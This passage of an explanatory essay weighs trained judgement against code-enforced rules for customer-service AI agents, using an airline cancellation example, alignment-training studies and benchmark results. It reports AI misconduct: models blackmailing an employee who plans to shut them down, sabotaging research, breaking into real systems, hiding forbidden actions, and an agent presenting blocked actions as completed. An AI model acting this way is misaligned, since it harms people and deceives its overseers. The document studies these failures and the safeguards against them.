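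The model can fail to follow each of the three rules for a different reason. A customer might claim to have already given the security code to a colleague, and the model might accept that. To apply the refund rule, the model has to compare two times, perhaps in different time zones, while writing text. To apply the confirmation rule, it has to decide whether "fine, whatever" means yes, which is a problem for a script as well.

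Anthropic's hard constraints have the same limitation as the airline's rules. The constitution can prohibit an action absolutely, but the model can still have a very small chance of taking it. This is one reason developers also put separate safeguards around their models.

### Does the training carry over to new situations?

Neither an airline nor Anthropic can train a model on every conversation the model will have, so this approach depends on what the model does in situations unlike its training examples.

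Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic, mostly with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested for serious misconduct using fictional scenarios that give the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, the model reads a company's emails and learns that the employee about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In the other two, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over the three scenarios.

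The researchers first generated scenarios much like the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did nothing wrong, and trained Sonnet 4 to imitate them. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then produced new transcripts with an extra instruction in the system prompt, urging the model to think about its role, be open and respect rules and norms, and removed the instruction before training. The model behaved as well in these transcripts as in the first set, but its replies gave more of its reasons for doing so. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

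Another dataset looked nothing like the tests. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant, which has no tools and nothing of its own at stake, gives a careful answer in line with the constitution. Training on three million tokens of this data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did better on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour. Most of the effect came from having Claude reread each answer beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite it. Without that step, misbehaviour went back up to 19%.

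Training a model on texts discussing the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems behaving well also cut its blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In separate runs on a smaller model, the gains from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

So there is good evidence that reasons transfer better than bare examples, at least for this kind of misconduct, but it is less clear that the reasons themselves cause the improvement. Rewriting an answer to fit the constitution may improve the advice as well as the explanation, and Kutasov and colleagues say that they can't fully explain several of their results. The tests are also very different from the work of an airline's help desk. A model can infer from general principles that blackmail is wrong, but not that the refund window is 24 hours rather than 48.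 Training of this kind might make a model more inclined to follow the airline's policy and better at handling gaps in it, but it wouldn't obviously make the model better at comparing two times.

Some of the failures in the same work matter more to an airline. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of the safety training used plain chat without tools, and it carried over badly to tests where the model could act. Adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to the training conversations made the models improve faster, even though the tools were never useful for the task. In one sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 also behaved much worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, as companies routinely do with their own assistants.

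Training a model on scenarios close to a test can improve its score without fixing its behavior elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide further support for transfer in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the faults on a benchmark held back from the agents, in long simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse than the best of the agents. However, researchers already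 knew how to measure all ten faults, and the hope is that learned limits will also work on problems nobody has thought to measure.

Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post also lists recent misconduct by Claude and other systems, including attacks on real people's computers and attempts to hide forbidden actions.

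Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) deals with incidents of this sort. In three of them, a mistake in setting up a security test gave Claude models internet access, and they broke into real systems. In another, the UK's AI Security Institute had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and it took a series of unauthorised actions. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, but also motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By then Anthropic had been using the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on its production models for months.

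The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found one training method much better than another, but the better method can still fall short of what a company needs, and Lindsey's remark is about how far such training gets in general. Given the incidents, it seems fair to expect a well-trained model to behave sensibly in most unfamiliar situations, with some serious exceptions.

### The argument from judgement

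Set out in steps, the case for learned limits runs like this:

1. No set of rules written in advance gives a good answer in every situation a system will meet.
2. Where the rules have no good answer, following them rigidly does harm or leaves people without help.
3. A capable model that has learned what the rules are for can often find a better answer.
4. Training can produce that ability, and a reliable tendency to use it, in situations unlike the training examples.
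5. The good this does outweighs the harm from cases in which the model departs from a rule that was right.

An organisation that accepts all five should set most of its limits through training and instructions, and keep fixed rules for a few extreme risks.

Defenders of scripts can accept the first step, since their fallback allows for it. The second step is weak for a company with enough staff to take the transfers, and stronger for one that has only a recording to answer calls at midnight. The third step is the easiest to accept today, at least for understanding what a customer wants.

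The fourth is the most doubtful. The experiments partly support it, but the incidents show its limits. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers. A reader or a model learns little from them about how to decide when two of the five values really conflict.

The fifth depends on the stakes, as the companies' own texts show. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI leaves bioweapons to case-by-case judgement. An airline could apply the same reasoning to refunds, where the stakes are lower, and decide that occasionally being too rigid would cost it less than occasionally being too generous.

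Critics object that even a strong learned tendency is not a guarantee. A bank that must never move money without an identity check needs more than a system that nearly always checks. Supporters of trained models reply that the script's guarantee covers only the graph, not the classifier that processes the messages. They also cite Anthropic's comparison with the senior professional. Companies already entrust refunds, loans and surgery to people whose good conduct is a learned tendency, and they manage the risk with training, supervision and limits on what each person may do.

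The first reply is right about rules that depend on meaning, such as whether the customer said yes. It doesn't help with the identity rule, because the script can't reach a refund without a match from the airline's computers, however badly a classifier misreads a message. The comparison with employees has a different weakness, which is that a thousand copies of one model share the same mistakes, unlike a thousand human agents. A customer who finds a phrase that works can post it online for everyone else. Employers also don't rely on character alone. For example, a bank clerk with excellent judgement still can't open the vault without a second key.

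## The case for letting the model talk and code decide

Supporters of hybrid systems want the language model to interpret requests and the code around it to check them before the system acts. For example, the model can work out which of two flights a customer wants to cancel. The code can then compare the booking time with a 24-hour limit, count failed attempts and refuse the cancellation, and it does so the same way every time.

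Rasa, a company that sells software for building conversational systems, made this division a design requirement. Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* that a system should carry out business rules reliably, without relying on a language model to keep track of every step and condition. The airline's three rules on identity, refunds and confirmation are steps or conditions of this kind.

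### An ancestor from 2017

The idea is older than today's language models. Williams, Asadi and Zweig (2017), in *Hybrid Code Networks*, had developers write a list of possible actions. Some were sentences with gaps, such as one that repeats a city's name and asks "right?", and others were calls to outside software. A neural network read the conversation and gave each action a probability. Code then applied a mask:

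p′(a) = m(a) · p(a) / Σ_b m(b) · p(b)

Here p(a) is the network's probability for action a, and m(a) is 1 if the code permits the action and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over every action b, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the network gives 0.5 to asking for the booking number, 0.4 to cancelling the flight and 0.1 to transferring the customer. The code sets m to 0 for cancelling until the customer passes the identity check. The probability of cancelling then falls to zero, and the other two rise to about 0.83 and 0.17. The mask makes a forbidden action impossible, while training can only make it very unlikely. Williams, Asadi and Zweig gave the example of a bank whose system must not retrieve account information until the user logs in.

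Their experiments mostly tested whether a network could choose well among written actions. On conversations between real people and restaurant-booking systems, handwritten rules reproduced 33% of the system's replies and the hybrids 53% to 56%. The versions with a mask did slightly worse than those without. On Microsoft's own customer support logs, the network needed only about 30 training conversations to outperform the company's existing rule-based system, but it had no mask because any question could reasonably follow any other. The case for the mask is therefore logical rather than experimental. It rules out replies the developer has forbidden, though it may not improve the average reply.

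### Six ways to divide the work

Later hybrids differ in how much they leave to code. This table runs roughly from the most to the least.

| Design | What code decides | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Generated wording | Every move | How to word each move |
| Commands for written flows | Every step within a task | Which task the customer wants and what details they gave |
| Alternating turns | When the model may speak freely, and for how long | What to say in those turns |
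| Dialogue rails | What follows a message that fits a written flow | How to label each message, what follows the rest, and the wording |
| State machines with prompts | The stages and often the moves between them | What to do within a stage |
| Constrained sampling | Which strings of text are allowed | Which allowed string to write |

The research system Genie, for example, generates its wording by giving a model a list of acts to put into words. In *On the Controllability of Large Language Models for Dialogue Interaction*, Wagner and Ultes (2024) measured how much such instructions affect what a model writes. They used conversations from MultiWOZ, a dataset in which people ask a human operator about restaurants, trains and hotels. Each operator reply is labeled with what it does, such as giving information, and they used these labels to simulate a dialogue manager. In one condition, the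 prompt specified what the next reply should do and which facts to include. In the other, the model received data on all the available options and had to decide for itself.

A classifier then judged 3,630 replies. GPT-3.5 made the same move as the operator 58% of the time when the prompt named that move, and 35% when it didn't. For Llama 3, the figures were 45% and 23%. In one conversation, the operator had been unable to book a hotel room for Tuesday. GPT-3.5 announced a successful booking when the prompt didn't name the move, and apologised that nothing was available when it did.

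The classifier was right only about three-quarters of the time, so the models may have followed the instructions more often than these figures suggest. But the comparison also favoured the controlled version, because its simulated manager always had access to the operator's move, while the other version may have had no information that the booking had failed. Both models are also old now.

### Commands for a written flow

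In Rasa's system, CALM, the model mainly reads the conversation so far and translates the latest message into a short list of commands, usually one to three. There are only seven kinds of command. StartFlow begins a task, CancelFlow abandons it and SetSlot stores a detail. Clarify makes the system ask which of several tasks the customer means, and HumanHandoff transfers the customer to a person. The other two are for small talk and general questions. Code checks the commands, updates its record and carries out the task, using replies that the developer wrote in advance.

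The developer writes each task as a flow, which lists the information to collect, the functions to run and any branches. A flow covers only the case where the customer answers every question, and built-in patterns handle corrections, interruptions and changes of mind. The code keeps unfinished tasks on a stack, so if a customer asks about baggage fees halfway through a cancellation, that question goes on top and the cancellation resumes afterwards.

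Because the model receives the whole conversation, it can interpret messages that would be hard for an intent classifier to label. In one example from Bocklisch and colleagues, the system asks whether the user is travelling in economy class and the user replies, "sadly". The model writes SetSlot(economy_class, true). When a bank customer types only "card", the model writes a Clarify command, and the system asks whether they want to freeze, unfreeze or cancel their card.

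Bocklisch and colleagues built the same banking assistant with CALM and with Rasa's older intent classifier. The CALM version, using GPT-4, passed 68 of 71 test conversations, and the older version passed 34. Developers had used those tests as a guide while building both versions, and the tests varied what users did much more than how they phrased it. The results therefore support the claim that CALM makes complicated conversations easier to build more than the claim that it would understand 96% of real customers. *ADL* (2025), an outside paper that proposes its own language for writing chatbots, also describes CALM as strictly following its predefined logic.

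### One message through the airline's flow

The airline could write its cancellation task like this, in a simplified version of Rasa's format:

```
cancel_flight:
  - collect: flight
  - collect: booking_number
  - collect: security_code
  - action: look_up_booking
  - if identity_matched is false: transfer to an agent
  - action: check_refund_rule
  - collect: confirmed
  - action: cancel_and_refund_if_due
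```

A customer opens with "Cancel my flight home from Denver but keep the one going out." The airline's state machine would have labelled this *cancel* and offered to cancel the flight to Denver. Here the model should write two commands:

```
StartFlow(cancel_flight)
SetSlot(flight, return)
```

Code then changes the dialogue state:

| Entry | Before the message | After the message |
|---|---|---|
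| Task in progress | none | cancel_flight |
| flight | empty | return |
| booking_number | empty | empty |
| identity_matched | false | false |
| confirmed | empty | empty |

The customer has already answered the flow's first question, so the code moves to the second step and sends its template, "What is your booking number?" The request to keep the outbound flight needs no command, because the flow cancels only the flight in the slot. Once the customer passes the identity check, the code applies the refund rule and asks them to confirm, naming the flight and saying whether they will get their money back.

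Suppose the model writes SetSlot(flight, outbound) instead. The system still asks for the booking number, so the customer can't tell that anything is wrong. The identity check works, and the code applies the refund rule correctly to the wrong flight. The customer can see the mistake only at the confirmation question: "I can cancel your flight to Denver, but the fare is not refundable. Shall I go ahead?"

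An attentive customer would object, but they might answer "Yes, the flight home". The model might then take the first word as the answer and write SetSlot(confirmed, true). The airline would cancel the wrong flight, even though its code had run every check in the right order.

Other errors would do less harm. If the model started a flow for changing seats, the customer would get an odd question and could correct the mistake. An unnecessary HumanHandoff would waste an agent's time. The model couldn't issue a refund that wasn't due, as long as only the airline's functions can set identity_matched and the result of the refund check. If the model could set those entries, a customer who claimed to have passed the identity check might persuade it to record that they had. An airline using this design therefore has to restrict which parts of the record the model can change, as well as which tasks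 it can start.

Rasa also offers an optional component that uses a model to reword the templates to suit the conversation. Bocklisch and colleagues warn that the new wording might not keep the original meaning. A harmless-looking rewording of "the fare is not refundable" could cost the airline money, so the airline might turn rewording off for some sentences.

### Letting the model speak for a few turns

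A social chatbot has no procedure to follow, but it can still wander off topic or contradict itself. Stanford's Chirpy Cardinal, which came second in two of Amazon's competitions for such chatbots, alternated between scripted and generated turns. Stanford HAI's *How to Create Better Chatbot Conversations* (2021) reports that the team found models were better at continuing a conversation than starting one, so the chatbot opened with a scripted question and let the model take over for only a few turns.

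*Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Chi, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version. Separate modules handled topics such as food, films and sport, mostly with handwritten dialogue trees. One module let a language model chat freely, but the code ended its turn after five exchanges because the quality fell quickly.

The developers also wrote the first half of some sentences and let the model finish them. When a user described a personal problem, the code might supply "That sounds frustrating. I hope that" and the model might add "she feels better soon." Another method filled a gap in a template using a text about the subject. For example, a sentence praising Keanu Reeves in *The Matrix* ended with "their ability to freeze time".

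Users gave this version an average of 3.58 out of 5, slightly above the 3.47 average across all the teams. The five-turn limit reflects the models of that time, and a current model can keep up a conversation for much longer. Scripted turns had problems too. Some users complained that the earlier version asked too many questions, and the team noticed that it pushed people towards films because it was good at discussing them.

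An airline could use the same division differently, with code running the cancellation and a model free to talk about what to do in Denver. Its developers would have to decide when to switch between the two and make sure the model couldn't promise a refund.

### Rails and prompted states

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from Nvidia, uses code to choose the next step for some messages and a model to choose it for the rest. Developers script the dialogue as "flows" in Colang, a small language made for the purpose. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) describe three stages in *NeMo Guardrails*. First, a model gives the user's message a short label in plain English. Next, if a flow covers that label, code takes the next step from the flow; otherwise, a model chooses it. Finally, a model writes the reply. For example, a developer can require that a question about politics lead to a step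 called "bot inform cannot answer".

The labels resemble intents, but the developer supplies only examples, and the model can invent others. Rebedea and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 produced a particularly wide variety, so they suggest accepting a label that is close to one the developer wrote. The model can also extend the flows by analogy. If the developer has written a flow for booking bus tickets and the customer wants a flight, the model is supposed to generate a similar flow. That makes the system more flexible, but it also means developers have approved only part of what it may do.

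Some of the toolkit's safety checks also depend on a model. To check facts, the code prompts a model to judge whether a reply follows from a given text. Rebedea and colleagues found that the models they tested were correct about 80% of the time, and they recommend against using the toolkit as the only safeguard.

State machines with prompts give the model more work in each step, but usually keep the order of the steps outside it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *StateFlow*, define a transition function

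δ: S × Γ* → S

where S is the set of states and Γ* is the set of possible histories, including the model's messages and the results of its tools. Each state has its own instructions and tools. For questions about a database, the system first looks at the tables, then writes a query and checks the result, with a separate state for errors. Code often picks the next state by looking for a particular string, such as an error message. When the history is too varied for that, another call to a model can decide.

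Wu and colleagues compared this with ReAct, a common method in which one long prompt asks a model to alternate between reasoning and acting. On 1,034 database questions, GPT-4 succeeded 69% of the time with the state machine and 60% with ReAct. Adding a better order of steps to the ReAct prompt didn't help GPT-4, which scored 58%. It raised GPT-3.5's score from 51% to 58%, but the state machine reached 64%. The state machine was also much cheaper, because each state needs only a short prompt. These tasks are not conversations, and both models are old, but the comparison separates the effect of a good procedure from the effect of code that enforces it.

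*SHERPA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses state machines whose states can contain other states. In one task, the model had to answer questions about a scene, such as how many metal objects there would be without the spheres. The model listed the objects that fitted and ordinary code counted them. Across three tasks and several models, the state machines improved on a direct prompt in 12 of 15 comparisons. The smaller general-purpose models always improved, but GPT-4o did slightly worse on two of the three tasks. Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may already handle these tasks well without the extra structure, and note that they designed the state machines using smaller models.

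Code can enforce limits even when a model does most of the reasoning. Bhavsar, Ereifej and Gurusami (2025), in *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval*, built an assistant for engineers who work with light-based technology. Its code stops the search after five rounds and rejects any citation that doesn't match a document the system has retrieved.

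An airline could build the same kind of machine, with an IDENTIFY state that tells the model to ask for the booking number and gives it no cancellation tool. But the identity rule would be secure only if the airline's lookup triggered the move to the next state. If another model decided whether the customer had proved their identity, the rule would again depend on a learned tendency. JourneyBench, a test for customer support systems, includes an agent built on this pattern.

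### Limits on the words themselves

Code can also restrict which token a model samples next, which researchers call constrained decoding. This uses the same formula as Hybrid Code Networks, but with tokens instead of actions. A finite automaton, a state machine that reads text, tracks what the model has written. At each step, the code looks up which tokens the automaton allows next and sets the probability of every other token to zero (*SGLang*, 2023).

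Suppose the airline's model has to name one of its fourteen functions. Once it has written "cancel_", it can only choose tokens that continue towards "cancel_reservation". It can't misspell the name or invent a function that doesn't exist.

Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, deal with much longer lists, such as a medical classification with 74,719 codes. They report that OpenAI allowed at most 1,000 values in a list and that Google's Gemini failed at around 120. Their method stores the values in a tree, where values with the same beginning share a branch, and computes the allowed tokens at each point in advance. It prepared lists of up to 10,000 values in under a tenth of a second.

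The method guarantees that the output is on the list, but the model can still pick the wrong item. "cancel_reservation" is a valid name whether or not the customer has agreed to cancel. An airline can prevent some of these errors by changing the list during the conversation. If the code leaves out cancel_reservation until the identity check has succeeded, the model can't write the call before then. The airline could get the same result with a gate, which would let the model write the call but block it from running until the check had succeeded.

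Constraints can also interfere with the model's reasoning. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) gave the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 a set of school mathematics problems. The model got 66% right when it wrote freely and 49% when it had to put both its reasoning and its answer into a fixed format. When it reasoned freely and the code imposed the format only on the final answer, it got 78%.

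Part of that rise may come from the scoring, because a free answer counted only if the model introduced it with the expected phrase. A second model, Gemma 2, did slightly better with the format than without it. So constraints don't always reduce accuracy, but it seems sensible to let a model work out what the customer wants before forcing it to choose a command.

### Plans drafted before release

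Maraev and colleagues object to designs in which a model can still affect the course of a live conversation, arguing that it is difficult or impossible to guarantee that guardrails will always work. Their 2025 proposal therefore combines three methods and uses the model mostly before release.

Statecharts handle routines that people carry out almost by reflex, such as taking turns to speak or spelling out a name. Information-state rules manage the rest of the conversation, using plans that the language model has drafted for the subject. For example, a plan for finding the room of a lecture is to find out the course, find out the day and look up the room.

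This division makes the model's task smaller. A complete script would have to cover every order in which people might give the details and every question they might ask along the way. Here the general rules handle those variations, so the model drafts only a default plan. For an airline, the plan would list the facts to collect, the checks to make and the question to ask before cancelling.

The rules would also carry out a bad plan. If the model left out the identity check and nobody noticed, every customer could skip it. But the error would be in a short document that somebody could read before release. Maraev and colleagues also suggest using a model to interpret what users say, so users could still be misunderstood. Two of the three work at Talkamatic, a company that sells a tool based on the same idea.

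### Salesforce's return to fixed rules

Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, has moved from prompts back towards rules. Agentforce, its product for building AI agents, originally left most decisions to a model. The model chose the topic that best fitted a request, then chose an action. Code ran the action, and the model chose again until it could answer. Companies could filter the available topics and actions, but couldn't require one action to follow another. Many wrote longer and longer prompts instead.

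Salesforce's *Doomprompting Won't Get You Predictable AI Agents* puts the success rate of such instructions at 95% and calls the other 5% "a dealbreaker for most companies" in tasks like handling returns. Salesforce gives no test results for these numbers, so they are best read as an illustration. Shrivastava (2026), in *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals*, makes the same point with a rule much like the airline's. A company can tell a model to verify customers before discussing their orders, but the prompt can't guarantee that it always will.

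In October 2025, *Introducing Hybrid Reasoning with Agent Script* (Winkelmeyer, 2025) announced the company's answer, a language called Agent Script. Developers can use it to write conditions, fix the order of actions and specify when the agent changes topic. Software then turns the script into a graph that the agent follows. In Winkelmeyer's example, a weather service, a paragraph of English used to tell the model to call the forecast function with the user's city. Now the script takes the city from a stored variable and saves the forecast under a fixed name. The model still reads instructions in English and decides how many days to ask for.

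In Salesforce's design guide, deterministic instructions run as code "with no LLM involvement", and the model interprets the rest. Companies can choose how much to make deterministic. Kharrat, a director of product management at Salesforce, describes six levels of control, with Agent Script as the strictest.

In December 2025, The Information reported that Salesforce executives' trust in language models had declined. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior marketing executive, as saying, "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago". It also reports that agents lost focus when users asked distracting questions. Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce's AI division, disputed that account in an interview with Morgan for *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* He praised the models but said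 that "the LLM alone is not sufficient" and that 90% consistency was not acceptable in finance or healthcare.

Salesforce profits if customers decide they need its scripting language, but it had also been selling the model-driven version, so its criticism of long prompts was also a criticism of its own product. Rasa and Talkamatic have a similar commercial interest in hybrids. Salesforce's change of direction is useful evidence of the problems its customers had with the models of 2025, but one company's decision is weak evidence about the whole industry, and models have improved since then.

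### Where the hard decision goes

Critics of hybrids argue that the code makes the easy decisions reliable but doesn't make the model any better at the hard part of a conversation, which is understanding what someone means. If the model takes a customer's sarcastic "fine, whatever" as a yes, code that works correctly will still follow the wrong branch.

Supporters reply that the model can do only limited damage when it misreads a user. In a system like CALM, the model chooses from a finite list of commands, each of which starts or changes a procedure that people have written. A mistake in this hybrid can do no more harm than the code permits at that point in the conversation. Before the identity check, the worst outcome might be an irrelevant question or an unnecessary transfer. With free generation, a mistake could produce almost anything, including a discount the airline has never offered.

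This is a good argument for CALM, but it doesn't apply equally to every hybrid. In NeMo Guardrails, the model can invent labels and choose steps that no developer wrote. In StateFlow, a state may let the model write any database query. Even in CALM, only the list of commands is finite, because the values in SetSlot can be open text. A bank might have a single command for setting the recipient of a transfer, but the model could fill in any wrong name. The bank could reduce this risk by having code accept only names from the customer's saved contacts.

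A finite list of actions can still allow serious mistakes. If the airline has approved cancelling flights, the model can cancel the wrong one, and the customer may not be able to get the seat back. A confirmation question reduces this risk because the model has to pick the wrong flight and the customer has to miss the error. To take invented figures, if the model picked the wrong flight in 2% of conversations and a tenth of those errors got past the confirmation question, 20 customers in every 10,000 would lose a flight they wanted to keep, instead of 200.

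The weak point is that a model also interprets the answer to the confirmation question. For that step, the airline could replace the typed reply with two buttons and print the flight's date and destination on the one that cancels it.

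## Which approach follows a procedure more reliably

An airline may cancel thousands of bookings a week, and its rules on identity, refunds and confirmation apply to each one. A system that handles most cancellations correctly can still treat two customers with the same request differently, so researchers run each test task several times and measure the share of tasks on which the system succeeds every time.

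### Succeeding every time

The usual measure is pass^k, the chance that a system succeeds on the same task in all of k separate attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass^k = pᵏ

A system that succeeds on 90% of its attempts at a task has about a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. The estimator came with τ-bench, and later work such as *CAST* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, still uses it. If a system tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

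pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With three successes in four runs, pass^1 is 3/4, pass^2 is 3/6 and pass^4 is zero. Squaring the success rate would give 0.56 for pass^2, and that shortcut comes out too high on average. The final score is the mean over all tasks.

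The share of tasks that a system completes on every attempt depends partly on how its failures are spread across tasks. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT 5.4 four times on each of τ²-Bench's 50 airline tasks. It succeeded on 64% of single attempts, and it succeeded all four times on 46% of the tasks. If every task had the same 64% chance of success, it would have succeeded all four times on only about 17%. The model was dependable on some tasks and repeatedly failed others. This is better for an airline than random failure, because the airline can look for a common cause or send those requests to a person.

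### Scores on τ-bench and its successors

In τ-bench, a second model plays the customer. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), each task gives this simulated customer an identity, a history and a goal, while the system under test has tools and a policy to follow. τ²-Bench added technical support for mobile phones, where the customer also has tools, such as the airplane mode switch, and the system has to talk them through the repair.

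The best models complete almost all of the telecom tasks. The top three score between 98.8% and 99.1% on the *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

Newer tests leave much more room for improvement. Sierra, the company that develops the series, describes in *τ-Knowledge* a banking domain built around 698 documents, where a system has to find the relevant rules before it can apply them. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* is 51.3%, and some of the failures probably occur because the system doesn't find the right rules.

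In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the banking test in its main index with a private set of 657 business workflows. A system that breaks any guardrail gets no credit for that workflow. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed every objective without a violation in 41.6% of the workflows, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 32.1%. With credit for partly finished workflows, Astra scored 68.5%.

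*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) comes closer to the airline's problem. This benchmark, by three Salesforce employees, has 555 customer service and sales tasks. Each task has its own checks, which can cover the actions taken, their order, the reply, the final records and anything the system must not do. A system passes a task only if it passes every check. In one run, the system processed a $15.50 purchase twice. It passed the checks on its reply, its actions and their order, and failed only because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 instead of 155.

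Sixteen systems scored between 64% and 84% in October 2026. The leader, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 85.5% over three rounds and passed 78.2% of the tasks in all three. Each model worked inside a graph that gave it separate instructions and tools for each kind of request, so these are scores for hybrid systems.

On the 165 tasks that include a prohibition, the systems respected every prohibition in 91.2% of trials but passed all the checks in only 66.8%. In almost three-quarters of the failures, the system took no forbidden action but left out a required step or got it wrong. A gate would not have helped in these cases because it can only refuse actions.

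The older scores call for some caution because 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, such as incorrect answer keys, according to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*. Sierra released corrections in March 2026, according to Barres, one of the benchmark's developers. But in October, *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Japanese, reported that some tasks were still unsolvable and that the method of combining scores overstated some models' performance. Simulated customers are another source of error. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measures how much their behaviour differs from real people's on 165 of these tasks.

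A leaderboard also can't separate the effect of a better model from the effect of better structure around it. Doing that requires testing the same model with different structures.

### The same model under tighter control

In September 2026, *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han) tested an agent that manages a procurement project, with steps such as requesting quotations, selecting a vendor and placing the order. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asks for steps out of order, cancels one partway through and mentions some that are already finished. The agent must carry out each step once, after its prerequisites, and repeat a step only if the user clearly tells it to.

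The researchers represent the state of the project as G = (V, E, σ, α):

- V is the set of steps.
- E is the set of prerequisites, so (u, v) in E means that step v requires step u.
- σ gives each step one of four statuses: to do, blocked, done or cancelled.
- α is the set of finished steps that the user has explicitly asked to repeat.

For the airline, V would include the identity check and the refund, and E would contain the pair (identity check, refund). A refund would stay blocked until the check was done.

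Zhang and colleagues gave the agent this information in four ways. In the first condition, it had only the plan and the conversation transcript. In the second, it also received an accurate checklist every turn. In the third, a separate call to the model identified which step the user meant, and code then inserted a directive, such as an instruction to execute the step now or a note that it was already done. The fourth added a gate that blocked the recording of any action that conflicted with the state.

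An episode counted as a success only if the agent handled every step correctly. The table gives the success rates for ten-step projects, with each rate based on 128 episodes. The two models, both open and from the Qwen family, have 235 billion and 35 billion parameters.

| | 235B, no reasoning | 235B, reasoning each turn | 35B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
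| Accurate checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Directives | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Directives and a gate | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The most surprising result is that the 235B model scored higher with a status list it wrote itself (0.70) than with an accurate checklist (0.55), even though nobody checked its own list for errors. In one episode with the checklist, the user mentioned a finished step without asking for it again. The model replied that the checklist already marked the step as done, and then did it a second time.

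A directive works only if the model follows it. On a denser set of 15-step projects, when the right response was to do nothing, the 35B model complied 85% of the time and the 235B model 95%. The gate doesn't depend on the model following instructions, so its scores barely change from one column to the next. With reasoning, directives and the gate no longer differed significantly. Part of the gate's lead without reasoning also came from the scoring, which counted a work-order code quoted in a refusal as repeated work. Under a more lenient rule, the difference for the 235B model was no longer significant.

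The gate works less well when the wording of requests varies. In the main experiment, the user's requests followed fixed templates. When another model reworded them all, the error rate of the program that matched requests to steps rose from zero to about 2.3% of turns, or roughly one mistake per 44-turn conversation. Success with the gate fell from 1.00 to 0.78, and success with directives fell from 0.92 to 0.58. The transcript and checklist conditions, which don't use the matching program, showed no significant change. The gate still had a higher success rate than the checklist, at 0.78 against 0.61, but by a much smaller margin than before.

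Refusals could also mislead the user. In 70 of the 86 cases where the gate refused an action by the 35B model, the model's reply read as though it had completed the action. An airline customer in that position would believe their cancellation had gone through. Zhang and colleagues removed the problem by having the code report each refusal in the same turn.

The design was also tried on tests written by other people. Turning τ²-Bench's airline policy into a gate raised the 235B model's success rate on single attempts from 0.39 to 0.54 and reduced the share of episodes with a wrongful change to a booking from 54% to 35%. The gate made no difference for the 35B model, which rarely attempted such changes.

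Enforcement lowered scores on PM-Bench, where a model must recognise from ordinary text that the moment for a planned action has arrived. The 235B model scored 0.77 when it was only shown the record, and between 0.70 and 0.72 with directives or a gate. For the 35B model, a gate that enforced the matching program's judgement lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.55. The gate blocked about 22 actions per run, and 17 of those actions were correct.

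A gate is most useful when the model often breaks a rule and code can reliably detect the violation. Code can reliably detect violations of the airline's identity rule, but it can do the same for the confirmation rule only if the customer answers by pressing a button.

### A second model with a map of the policy

Kang, Yu and Hwang instead built a system that guides the agent towards the right step before it tries a wrong one. A language model first turns the written policy into a graph of steps and decisions, and the researchers check that graph by hand. During a conversation, a separate model, the verifier, reads each new message from the customer. It starts from the place in the graph that the code saved last time, moves forward through every step already satisfied, and stops at the first one that isn't. It then sends the agent a note on what to do next.

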